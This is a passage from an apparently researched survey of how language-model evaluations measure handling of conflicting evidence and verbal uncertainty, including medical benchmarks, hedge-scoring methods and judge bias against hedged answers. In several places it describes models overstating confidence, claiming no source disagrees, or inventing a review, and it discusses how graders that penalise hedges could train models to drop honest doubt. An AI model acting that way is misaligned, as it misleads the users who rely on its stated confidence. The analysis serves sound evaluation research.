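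### Finding the conflict in a set of passages

An evaluator can rule out a model's ignorance of the evidence by giving it the documents. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consensus or Conflict?* with NATCONFQA, a benchmark they built from fact-checking datasets. On this benchmark, a good reply lists every valid answer and identifies which pairs conflict.

Identifying what sources disagree about is harder than it sounds, because different answers are often compatible. Suppose someone asks which side effects a drug has, and one passage reports nausea, another reports headaches, and a third reports no headaches. Only the two statements about headaches conflict. A model that replied "the sources disagree" would be correct, but it would leave out that the disagreement is about headaches.

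The benchmark in *Consensus or Conflict?* has 269 questions with a conflict and 408 without, so a model can't do well by reporting a conflict every time. Each question comes with about six passages on average, and the questions with a conflict average 1.3 conflicting pairs. Nachshoni and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They found that the models were fragile when handling various types of conflict and used flawed strategies to resolve them. These were strong models in early 2025, and newer ones may read the passages more carefully.

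### Judging the studies

Answering the migraine question well requires spotting that the two trials conflict and judging how much each one shows. MedEvidence tests this by comparing a model's verdict with a Cochrane review's. Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models available in 2025. DeepSeek V3 did best with 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Every model got the same 53 of the 284 questions wrong.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Even the better models rarely chose that label and often confused it with "no difference". A patient who is told that a supplement makes no difference, when its effect is actually uncertain, might give up something that could turn out to work.

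The prompt may have caused some of the mistakes. It lists the five labels but doesn't define them, so a model has to infer how the annotators distinguished "uncertain effect", "insufficient data" and "no difference". A careful doctor who saw only the prompt would probably make some mistakes too. But some of the models' mistakes would have happened however the labels were defined.

On the question about Covid-19 testing in schools, for example, DeepSeek V3 chose "no difference" because the infection rates in the two groups were almost the same, with a ratio of 0.96. The margin of error ran from about 0.75 to 1.22, so the true effect could have been anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more. DeepSeek V3 also relied on a figure for infections with symptoms, although the question asked about all infections. None of the 24 models gave the reviewers' answer, "uncertain effect".

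Another question was whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue. The only relevant study was in people with Parkinson's disease. DeepSeek V3 answered that the drug does, because fatigue fell significantly in patients who took it but not significantly in those on placebo. This doesn't show that the groups differ, since the placebo result may only just have missed the threshold for significance. The reviewers concluded "no difference", and again every model was wrong.

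These two questions had only one study each, so the models had no conflict to resolve. No model reached 60% accuracy on single-source questions as a whole. Much of the models' apparent difficulty with conflicting evidence may therefore come from failing to read individual trials critically.

Polzak and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's verdict, and 41% of the time when none did. They interpret this as a lack of scepticism, with the model repeating what the studies report even when the reviewers have reason to conclude something else.

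That interpretation is plausible, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Polzak and colleagues counted a study as agreeing with the review if DeepSeek V3, shown only that study, gave the same answer as the review. When a question has only one study, this is nearly the same as testing whether DeepSeek V3 answers the question correctly. Some of the gap between 92% and 41% therefore comes from how agreement was measured.

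They also found that accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence, which the Cochrane reviewers had graded. Using the reviewers' grades avoids the circularity but has a different weakness. When the evidence is very uncertain, the right label tends to be "uncertain effect", which the models avoid. The trend could come from poor judgment of weak studies, from reluctance to use that label, or from both.

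Polzak and colleagues then used a second prompt to make the models consider study quality. They told each model to act as the author of a Cochrane review, summarise each study's design and population, grade the study using a table of evidence levels, and answer from its summaries. Accuracy still depended on how certain the evidence was. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

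This doesn't show that models can't learn to judge evidence. The new prompt also made them answer from their own summaries instead of the studies, and a summary may not mention missing data or a wide margin of error that should have made them less confident. The table of evidence levels ranks studies largely by type, so it would have helped little with a randomised trial that was missing many of its test results.

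Developers have released much stronger models since then. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) is a newer test of agents that search the medical literature themselves, and it uses Cochrane conclusions published from July 2026, which older models can't have memorised. Its results are provisional because the set is small, the author drafted the rubrics from the reviews' findings while physicians' checks were still under way, and nobody has yet compared its model judges with physicians.

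### How far should one result move a model?

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on biological hypotheses such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in this line of cancer cells". The researchers already had an experimental answer for each hypothesis, which they withheld from the model. They gave the model up to 16 related results, for example from similar drugs or other cell lines, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. The benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 such cases for training and 6,000 for testing, from three areas of biology.

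Good answers here are well-calibrated probabilities that also separate true hypotheses from false ones. Half the hypotheses are true, so always answering 50% gives a Brier penalty of 0.25. Neither GPT-5.6-Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did significantly better than that. But both tended to give true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75 respectively, where 0.5 is chance.

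The models' probabilities were consistently too low, so they treated too many true hypotheses as unlikely. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but it differs from hedging towards 50%. A biologist might also have given low probabilities, because true and false hypotheses are not evenly balanced in the original datasets, and nobody had told the models that half of the hypotheses they were given were true. When Igoe and colleagues instructed the models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly, but the models became worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

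A poor final probability can come from a poor starting guess or from misjudging the evidence. To separate the two, Igoe and colleagues also took a sample of the cases and asked for a probability before showing any evidence and again after each result. They measured how far a result moved the model by its weight of evidence,

w = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₀ is the probability before the result and p₁ the probability after it. If a result moves a model from 50% to 80%, the odds go from 1 to 4, and w is log 4.

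Igoe and colleagues then checked these movements against the outcomes. When a result quadruples the odds a model gives a hypothesis, the hypothesis should have four times the odds of being true, compared with cases where the model started from the same belief and barely moved. If the real odds only double, a model that went from 50% to 80% overreacted, because it should have gone to about 67%. They found that models tend to overreact to individual results, and that the order in which models see the results affects their conclusions.

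The models also misjudged which results were relevant. Compared with a ranking by expert biologists, they gave too little weight to results from a different drug that works in the same way. All except a model that Igoe and colleagues had trained for the task also gave too much weight to broad summaries only indirectly related to the hypothesis. For the migraine question, a similar mistake would be discounting a trial of a closely related supplement while relying on a survey of what migraine patients buy.

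Igoe and colleagues greatly improved Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller open model, by training it on these cases with proper scoring rules. The best version had a Brier penalty of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.82, better than both larger models. But when they trained on two areas of biology and tested on the third, the model kept between 26% and 70% of its performance on the Brier score. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. A model trained to weigh gene experiments may therefore give sensible-looking probabilities about migraine trials without judging them well.

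EDB-Bio avoids the problem of missing outcomes by withholding an outcome that someone already has. This gives clear scores, but only for cases where the evidence was incomplete until an experiment settled the question. In many real disputes, experts have seen all the available evidence and still disagree about what it shows.

### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but results are mixed on whether this helps with contested questions. Fane and Surdeanu found that reasoning hurt more than it helped when models had to acknowledge disputed facts. On MedEvidence, DeepSeek V3 did better than its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1, but a Llama model trained on R1's output did better than the ordinary Llama version.

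ElephantBench gives the most favourable result for reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's share of complete replies by 14 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 13. Most Qwen3.5 models gained between 0.7 and 4.4 points. The two smallest did slightly worse, by about seven and four questions out of 1,094, which could easily be chance.

In two of those losses, reasoning seems to have turned "most sources agree" into "all sources agree". Without reasoning, the second-smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave 5 August 1962 as the date of Marilyn Monroe's death, with 4 August as the date in some accounts. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August, and its answer included the claim that "no reputable sources report a conflicting calendar date". The smallest model's answer about Frederick Douglass's year of birth changed in a similar way. Reasoning also produced a new false claim, since a statement that nobody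 disagrees can be checked just as a report of a dispute can.

The instructions may explain some of the difference between the studies. ElephantBench requires models to list every value they recall, so a model can use its reasoning to search its memory for more values. A model that treats the task as finding the one right answer may instead use its reasoning to reject the alternatives. An evaluator could test this by running the disputed Wikidata claims with and without ElephantBench's instructions.

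### Telling the failures apart

GPT-5.6-Sol's gain from reasoning also complicates the idea that ElephantBench measures models' knowledge. The extra accounts must already have been in the model's memory, but it didn't produce them with little or no reasoning. A partial reply therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the other accounts, even when the instructions invite it to report a disagreement. The evidence for missing knowledge is stronger on the 206 questions for which none of the 32 models gave every stored value.

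In the other designs, a model's failure can have different explanations. When a model fails to acknowledge one of Fane and Surdeanu's disputed claims, it may never have learned of the dispute, or it may have learned of it and left it out. NATCONFQA supplies the passages and asks for the conflicts, so a wrong answer means the model misread something. MedEvidence also supplies the studies, but its single label can't show whether a model overlooked a conflict, weighed the studies badly or misunderstood "uncertain effect". To find out, someone has to read the model's explanation, as Polzak and colleagues did for a few of DeepSeek V3's replies.

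The headline figures are therefore not comparable. Kimi-K3's 52% on ElephantBench and DeepSeek V3's 62% on MedEvidence measure different abilities, and a model could be excellent at one and poor at the other.

To find out why a model answered "yes", an evaluator could ask it the same question in three ways, each in a fresh conversation. The first is the plain question, as a user would ask it. The second also invites the model to report any existing disagreement about the answer, and the third adds the three trials.

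| Plain question | With an invitation | With the trials | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | "Yes" | "The trials conflict, and the effect is uncertain" | The model didn't know, or couldn't recall, that the trials conflict |
| "Yes" | "The trials conflict" | "The trials conflict, and the effect is uncertain" | It knew and left this out |
| "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" | It misjudges the trials, whatever it knew before |

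The middle row matters most for how evaluators award marks. If a model reports the conflict only when invited to, it has the knowledge it needs. It may have learned in training that a plain "yes" scores higher, and a different marking scheme could change that. In the other two rows, rewarding reports of a dispute wouldn't supply the missing knowledge or judgment, and might only teach the model to say "the trials conflict" about trials it has never read or can't assess.

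The evaluator would also have to ask the model some settled questions in the same three ways. Inviting a model to report disagreement strongly suggests that there is some, so a model that reported disagreement whenever invited would look well informed on the migraine question even if it couldn't tell contested questions from settled ones.

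## How can doubt expressed in words be scored?

Answers B and C both include "60%", so an evaluator can apply a formula such as the Brier score to them. In reply to an ordinary question, a chatbot is more likely to write "The supplement may help, but I'm not certain", which someone has to turn into a number before applying any formula.

### From a sentence to a score

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) sets out a procedure that several later studies have adapted. For example, a reply might state that Barack Obama is an American politician, then add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". A model judge splits the reply into two claims and looks for hedges attached to each, finding none for his career and two for his birth year. The judge scores each claim's decisiveness from 0 to 1, meaning the probability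 that someone who had read only this reply would assign to the claim. The evaluator then compares that score with either the truth of the claim or the model's own confidence in it.

When the evidence is contested, a judge can easily attach a hedge to the wrong claim. Suppose a model is asked whether a supplement works and answers, "I'm not sure, but I think the trials conflict." The doubt is about what the trials found. A judge that reads it as doubt about whether the supplement works will score a claim the model never made.

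### How people and model judges read a hedge

People broadly agree on the order of common hedges but not on their exact meaning. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 94 people read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and estimated the probability the speaker had in mind. Across 14 expressions, the most common readings rose in the expected order, but individual readings can vary considerably. Even an official definition can be wide. The IPCC's "likely" covers anything from 66% to 100%. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) treats both 30% and 70% as reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

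An average can hide differences in how people read the same expression. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put "possible" at about 51%, while the average for people was about 37%. But the human readings cluster near zero and near 50%, so few people read it as 37%. "Likely" and "unlikely" also don't add up to 100%, as exact opposites would. People's average readings of the two total 85%, and the models' total about 96%.

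The spread matters for scoring. If different readers give a claim different probabilities, with mean m and variance v, the average Brier penalty is

(m − o)² + v

where o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose half the readers take "I believe" to mean 30% and half take it to mean 70%. The average penalty is 0.29 whether or not the claim is true, compared with 0.25 for a plain "50%". An evaluator who averages the readings before scoring them misses the extra 0.04, which is the cost of using an ambiguous phrase. Many do average first. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), for example, sorts hedges into bins 0.05 wide by their mean human rating.

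Model judges also make errors. Tao and colleagues collected five human ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. On the test sentences, GPT-5 with Yona and colleagues' prompt had a root-mean-square error of about 17 percentage points. A simpler prompt reduced this to 14 points, and a small program trained on human ratings reduced it to 7. These figures probably understate how far a judge would be from an ordinary reader, because Tao and colleagues' screening kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. Some raters had clearly been careless, for instance by giving a refusal to answer 100% confidence, but the screening also removed any rating more than one standard deviation from the average for its confidence level, and some of those must have been honest differences in reading.

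How likely a judge rates a claim to be true can also affect how it interprets a hedge. When nobody could know whether a statement was true, seven of the ten models that Belem and colleagues tested interpreted hedges much as people do. When the statement could be checked, its truth affected the models' interpretations far more than people's. The models date from 2024, but the risk for contested questions is clear. A judge that rates the supplement as likely to work could read "probably" as 80%, while one that rates it as unlikely to work could read the same word as 60%.

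### Comparing the hedge with the truth

Linguistic calibration is the match between a reply's wording and how often its claims are true. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define it through the reader. Someone reads the model's text, later faces a related question, and forms a probability r for an answer. For a yes-or-no claim, the text is linguistically calibrated if

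Pr(the claim is true | the reader's probability is r) = r, for every r

Of all the claims that a doctor considers 70% likely after reading a model's case notes, 70% should turn out to be true. An evaluator can measure how far the notes fall short of this with calibration error, as when a model states its confidence in numbers. Because calibration is defined here for a particular reader, the same notes can be well calibrated for a doctor who takes "fairly sure" to mean 70% but badly calibrated for a patient who takes it to mean 95%.

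### Comparing the hedge with the model's own confidence

Faithfulness, in Yona and colleagues' sense, is the match between a reply's wording and the model's own confidence. To estimate that confidence, they ask the model the same question 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original claim. For a reply with n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dᵢ − cᵢ|

where dᵢ is the decisiveness of claim i and cᵢ is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict it. If a model flatly gives 1961 as a birth year but gives other years in half of its new answers, d is 1, c is 0.5 and faithfulness is 0.5.

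A false answer can be perfectly faithful. A model that has learned the wrong birth year, states it without a hedge and repeats it 20 times gets a faithfulness score of 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) classes such errors as honest mistakes. It argues that faithfulness is the more attainable goal because a model needs access only to its own state, not to the truth. The argument covers factual questions with clear answers and explicitly excludes contested claims.

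The models in the 2024 tests weren't faithful. Without an instruction to hedge, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and three smaller models never did, although their repeated answers often differed. Yona and colleagues averaged faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without the instruction. When they were told to hedge if unsure, the best score was 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on one question set.

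A model can score well on this average without telling the reader anything. If it worded every claim to sound 50% likely, it would be off by 0.25 on average, since its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its score would be 0.75, higher than that of any model in the test.

A developer can train for both goals. Band and colleagues first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 7B. Another model merged them into one paragraph, adding confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. Training Llama on the merged paragraphs taught it to report its own confidence. They then used reinforcement learning, with the logarithmic score, to reward text that led a simulated reader to give the right answer a high probability. The final model was about as accurate as versions trained only for factual accuracy, and much better calibrated.

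### Does a hedge keep its meaning?

A model might use words like "perhaps" differently from people but consistently. An evaluator could then learn what those words mean when the model uses them and interpret its replies correctly. Two studies have tested whether this would work, one by comparing the model's words with the truth and the other by comparing them with the model's own confidence.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, defined the meaning of a phrase such as "fairly certain" as the share of right answers among the replies that contain it. They built a dictionary of these values for each of seven models on each of seven question sets. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when they applied a dictionary to new questions from the same set, and 17.7 when they applied it to a different set. The order of the phrases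 by accuracy also differed widely between sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The models also gave numerical confidence, which had an average error of 16.6 points. Within a single question set, the words did better than the numbers, but this comparison favours the words because the dictionary had already been fitted to right and wrong answers from that set, while the numbers were left uncorrected. On unfamiliar questions, the numbers did better for six of the seven models.

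Liu and Cohan repeated the exercise in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), using the model's own confidence in place of the truth. They defined a phrase's meaning as the model's average confidence across all the sentences in which it used that phrase, and estimated that confidence by repeated sampling. They tested 13 models on 11 question sets. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

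| Model | Error on the same set | Error on other sets | Rank correlation across sets | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The high rank correlations are a little misleading because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Most models are reliably more confident when they don't hedge, and this accounts for much of the stable order. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell sharply for most of the models shown here. So a hedge from one of these models suggests lower confidence, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" may add little information about how confident the model is.

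A model can also have small errors without using hedges well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases differed very little in meaning. If every phrase goes with roughly the same confidence, a dictionary of the phrases will be accurate but nearly useless for telling confident answers from doubtful ones.

### Rewriting the hedges

Another program could replace unreliable hedges with better ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a method that does this and tracks how much readers differ. Three small language models stand in for human readers, and each rates three times how confident a reply sounds. The method fits a beta distribution to the nine ratings. It learns from the first 30% of a question set how far the average rating is from the truth, and corrects the average accordingly. It then looks up hedges that produce a similar spread of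 readings and has a language model rewrite the reply with them.

In tests with five open models, the rewriting reduced calibration error by 38% to 59% on average, depending on the question set and the source of the confidence estimate. When the correction came from a different question set, the reduction ranged from 12% to 62%. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was the best source of confidence estimates overall. The same three models supplied the readings for the hedges and rated the rewritten replies, so people might read the new wording differently.

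The name of the accompanying score, Faithfulness Divergence, invites confusion, because it compares a reply with the truth and not with the model's own confidence. If the readings follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the score is

(α + β) × KL(distribution after learning the truth ‖ distribution before)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution changes. The sum α + β is larger when readers agree more closely. Lower scores are better, so a claim that all readers took as near-certain gets a heavy penalty if it proves false.

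As an incentive, this score isn't proper. With α + β = 10, a model that is 90% sure has an expected penalty of 0.42 if readers take its words to mean 90% on average, but only 0.28 if they take them to mean 75%. The score also rewards ambiguity. For words with an average reading of 60%, reducing α + β from 10 to 1, which means readers disagree more, lowers the penalty from 0.32 to 0.21 if the claim is true and from 0.71 to 0.43 if it is false. Averaging the Brier penalty over readers penalizes ambiguity instead, which seems right for a reader who has to act on the words. The rewriting method doesn't train on Faithfulness Divergence, so these faults don't affect the gains in calibration.

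### Words for how firm the evidence is

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (July 2026) tested whether models can put into words both how likely an event is and how firm that estimate is. They gave nine models simulated forecasts, each made up of 100 probabilities for an event such as a flood. For each forecast, the models had to pick one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

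The score, from 0 to 1, depends on whether stronger phrases go with higher underlying values, with a penalty for phrases the model never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however firm the forecast was. Giving them the centre and concentration of each forecast directly did not help.

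The weak results for uncertainty are partly due to the test's design. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the forecast instead of its concentration, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The forecasts were also all fairly firm, with standard deviations of about 7 percentage points at most, so a person might well have described most of them with the same one or two phrases. A test with much looser forecasts would be closer to the migraine question.

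Evaluations can also ask models directly about the state of the evidence, for example by having them predict the IPCC's confidence labels. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct label from four options 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people who weren't climate experts. With web search it reached 89.3%, though it may sometimes have found the original sentence with its label. Most models overstated the experts' confidence, particularly for claims the experts had rated "low" or "medium".

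### Scoring B, C and D both ways

"The trials conflict" describes the evidence, while "I am not sure" describes the speaker. A scorer who converts both phrases to 50% loses this difference. Yona, Geva and Matias want a model's wording to show why it is uncertain.

C's reply makes three claims: that the trials conflict, that the review calls the effect uncertain, and that a benefit is about 60% likely. It states the first two without hedging, so their decisiveness is 1. Suppose both are true and the model repeats them whenever anyone asks. The table scores each answer against the truth (1 minus the Brier penalty) and against the model's own confidence. It gives the confidence-based score for two cases, one where 20 new replies split 12 to 8 in favour of a benefit and one where all 20 lean towards a benefit.

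| Answer | Truth: it works | Truth: it doesn't | Own confidence: replies split 12–8 | Own confidence: all lean towards a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C, scored only on its 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C, scored on all three claims | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| D, read as 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

B and C still tie when the scorer uses only the 60%, but scoring all three claims separates them in three of the four columns. D makes no claim about the supplement, so it shouldn't have a faithfulness score, and Yona and colleagues exclude such replies. A judge that reads D as 50% anyway can give it a score as high as 0.90.

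The last column shows that faithfulness can penalise an honest credence. The procedure removes the hedge before it looks for contradictions, so 20 replies of "probably, about 60%" count as complete agreement, and the model's confidence is scored as 1. B then gets 0.60, as if it had hedged without reason, while a model that answered "Yes, it works" every time would get 1.00. Sampling works well when a model half-remembers a birthday, because its doubt shows up as different answers, but a model that has read the three trials and settled on 60% may give the same answer every time. For contested questions, an evaluator would do better to check whether the stated probability stays the same across replies.

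An invented review also affects the two comparisons differently. If the review doesn't exist, C's score against the truth falls from 0.95 to 0.61 when the supplement works. C's faithfulness doesn't change as long as the model invents the same review every time, so only someone who looks for the review can catch the error. It is also better to keep the marks for the three claims separate, because an average would let a model offset a poor estimate by adding easy facts.

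### Why not just ask for a number?

Asking the model for a probability avoids most of these difficulties, because the evaluator can apply a proper scoring rule directly, without a dictionary or a judge to interpret "probably". But Tao and colleagues point out that users don't normally ask chatbots to state their confidence, so a test that relies on such an instruction measures something most users never see.

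Their results on SimpleQA show how much the choice can matter. They scored the hedges in replies to plain questions, the hedges in replies to questions that included an instruction to hedge when unsure, and the numbers that models stated on request.

| Model | Measure | Plain question | Told to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Calibration error | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
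| Claude Sonnet 4 | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | Calibration error | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Claude Sonnet 4's numerical confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its hedges separated them well when it was told to hedge. GPT-5 did better with numbers. When they weren't asked for numbers or hedges, neither model's replies gave users much help, and a good score on either of those measures would have hidden that.

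In a larger comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro. They found that hedges, as interpreted by a model judge, were better calibrated than stated numbers and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of this advantage was accidental for small models, which often ignored the instructions. The judge treated the resulting replies as uncertain, and many of them happened to be wrong.

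Numbers and words can both be useful if the evaluator collects them separately. The evaluator can ask the plain question first, score the reply as a user would read it, and then ask for a probability. If a model writes "the supplement works" and then gives 60%, its first reply was overconfident relative to the probability it gave, and the evaluator can tell this without knowing whether the supplement works.

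## Do people and model judges mark down honest uncertainty?

A grader who gives one mark for a whole reply may react to its tone as well as its content. If graders lower the mark for "probably" even when the answer is right, a developer who trains on those marks may end up with a model that leaves the word out. Researchers can test for this penalty by adding a hedge to an otherwise unchanged answer and checking whether the mark changes.

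### Adding a hedge to a right answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER to test this. They took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing had given to trivia and search-engine questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of each answer, one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" and one with a confident phrase such as "I am certain". The phrases were the 20 of each kind that models use most. The researchers checked the new versions by hand and corrected about 2% of them.

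Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the reply, and marked the reply correct or incorrect. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's 844 right answers.

| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
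| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Llama 3 8B, the smallest judge, rejected more than half of the right answers once they contained a hedge. GPT-4o, the newest of the five judges, still lost 19 percentage points. The effect was weaker on New Bing's answers, where Llama 3 8B lost 26 points and GPT-4o lost 7.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo, apparently by mistake, as an exception that accepted more answers with hedges than without. The figures above, from the breakdown by question set in their appendix, show that hedges lowered its acceptance rate too.

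Hedges also made judges reject more wrong answers. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers as originally written and 87% with a hedge added. So the hedge made this judge more likely to reject an answer, whether or not it matched the reference.

But some of EMBER's hedges change more than the tone. About a fifth of the hedges are "seems unlikely", "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer". One reply in the benchmark starts with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then names both a character and the actor who plays him. A judge that can only answer "yes" or "no" might reasonably reject a sentence like that, because it gives an answer after disclaiming one. The table therefore probably overstates how much judges would penalize a mild "probably".

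### Choosing between two answers

EMBER also has a paired test, in which the judge gets a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions and has to pick the right one without a reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| Judge | No hedges | Hedge on the wrong answer | Hedge on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 94.1% | 46.8% |
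| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 95.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 90.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 96.2% | 88.3% |

These judges would be more accurate if a model hedged only on its wrong answers. But a model can't identify its errors perfectly, so some of its honest hedges will be on right answers.

The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a ranking. When Llama 3 70B compared replies from two OpenAI models, it chose the stronger model's replies 58.6% of the time. That fell to 22.8% after Lee, Hwang and colleagues added hedges to the stronger model's replies.

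Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, ran a similar test in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. They started from 320 short factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and wrote every answer both directly and with a mild hedge such as "I think" or "probably".

In Datta and Baitalik's 80-item pilot, the judge accepted 95% of the direct correct answers but only 60% of the hedged ones. They then noticed that some of their Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the sentences and expanded the set to 5,120 items, the judge accepted 99.8% of the direct correct answers and 99.9% of the hedged ones. The questions were very easy to mark, which left little room for hedging to have an effect. Still, the result shows that a judge checking a single answer against a key can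 accept mildly hedged answers as often as direct ones.

The results were very different when the judge compared replies in pairs. The judge received the reference answer and had to choose the more correct of the two replies or declare a tie.

| Pair | Direct answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, direct wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

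The hedge almost never made the judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. But when both answers were right, the judge picked the direct one nearly every time, even though it could have declared a tie, as it usually did when both were wrong.

### Which answer should win?

A grader can be right to prefer a direct answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) argues that a competent grader should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. The Brier score gives the same order if a direct answer counts as 100% confidence and a hedged one as 60%.

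By that standard, Datta and Baitalik's judge could reasonably prefer direct answers when both answers were right, although its instructions covered only correctness. That preference is harder to defend when both were wrong, because a confident error is worse than a hedged one. When the judge picked a winner in those pairs, it chose the direct answer almost four times as often as the hedged one.

All of these judges are old. Newer ones are less erratic in some ways, but wording still affects them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed, while the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the median judge from 2026 picked the better of two responses 97% of the time, but only 30% of the time when the better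 one was given an emotional tone. Such a judge might well mark down a doubtful tone too, but neither result concerns hedges.

### What people do

Whether people mark down hedged answers seems to depend on whether they can check them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave nine people 100 EMBER answers along with the reference answers. Three people judged the original versions, three judged the confident versions and three judged the hedged versions, with accuracies of 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. A sample this small could miss a difference of a few points, but not one close to the 19 points GPT-4o lost.

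People who had to judge the facts for themselves did worse in an earlier study. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions looked for errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive replies. They also reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there.

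A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the replies, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. That alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since good replies may also sound more assertive.

A rater who hasn't seen the migraine trials is in the same position as the crowdworkers. They could easily judge A's "Yes, it works" to be more accurate than C's reply, even though C's reply is the one that matches the review.

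### What readers do with a hedge

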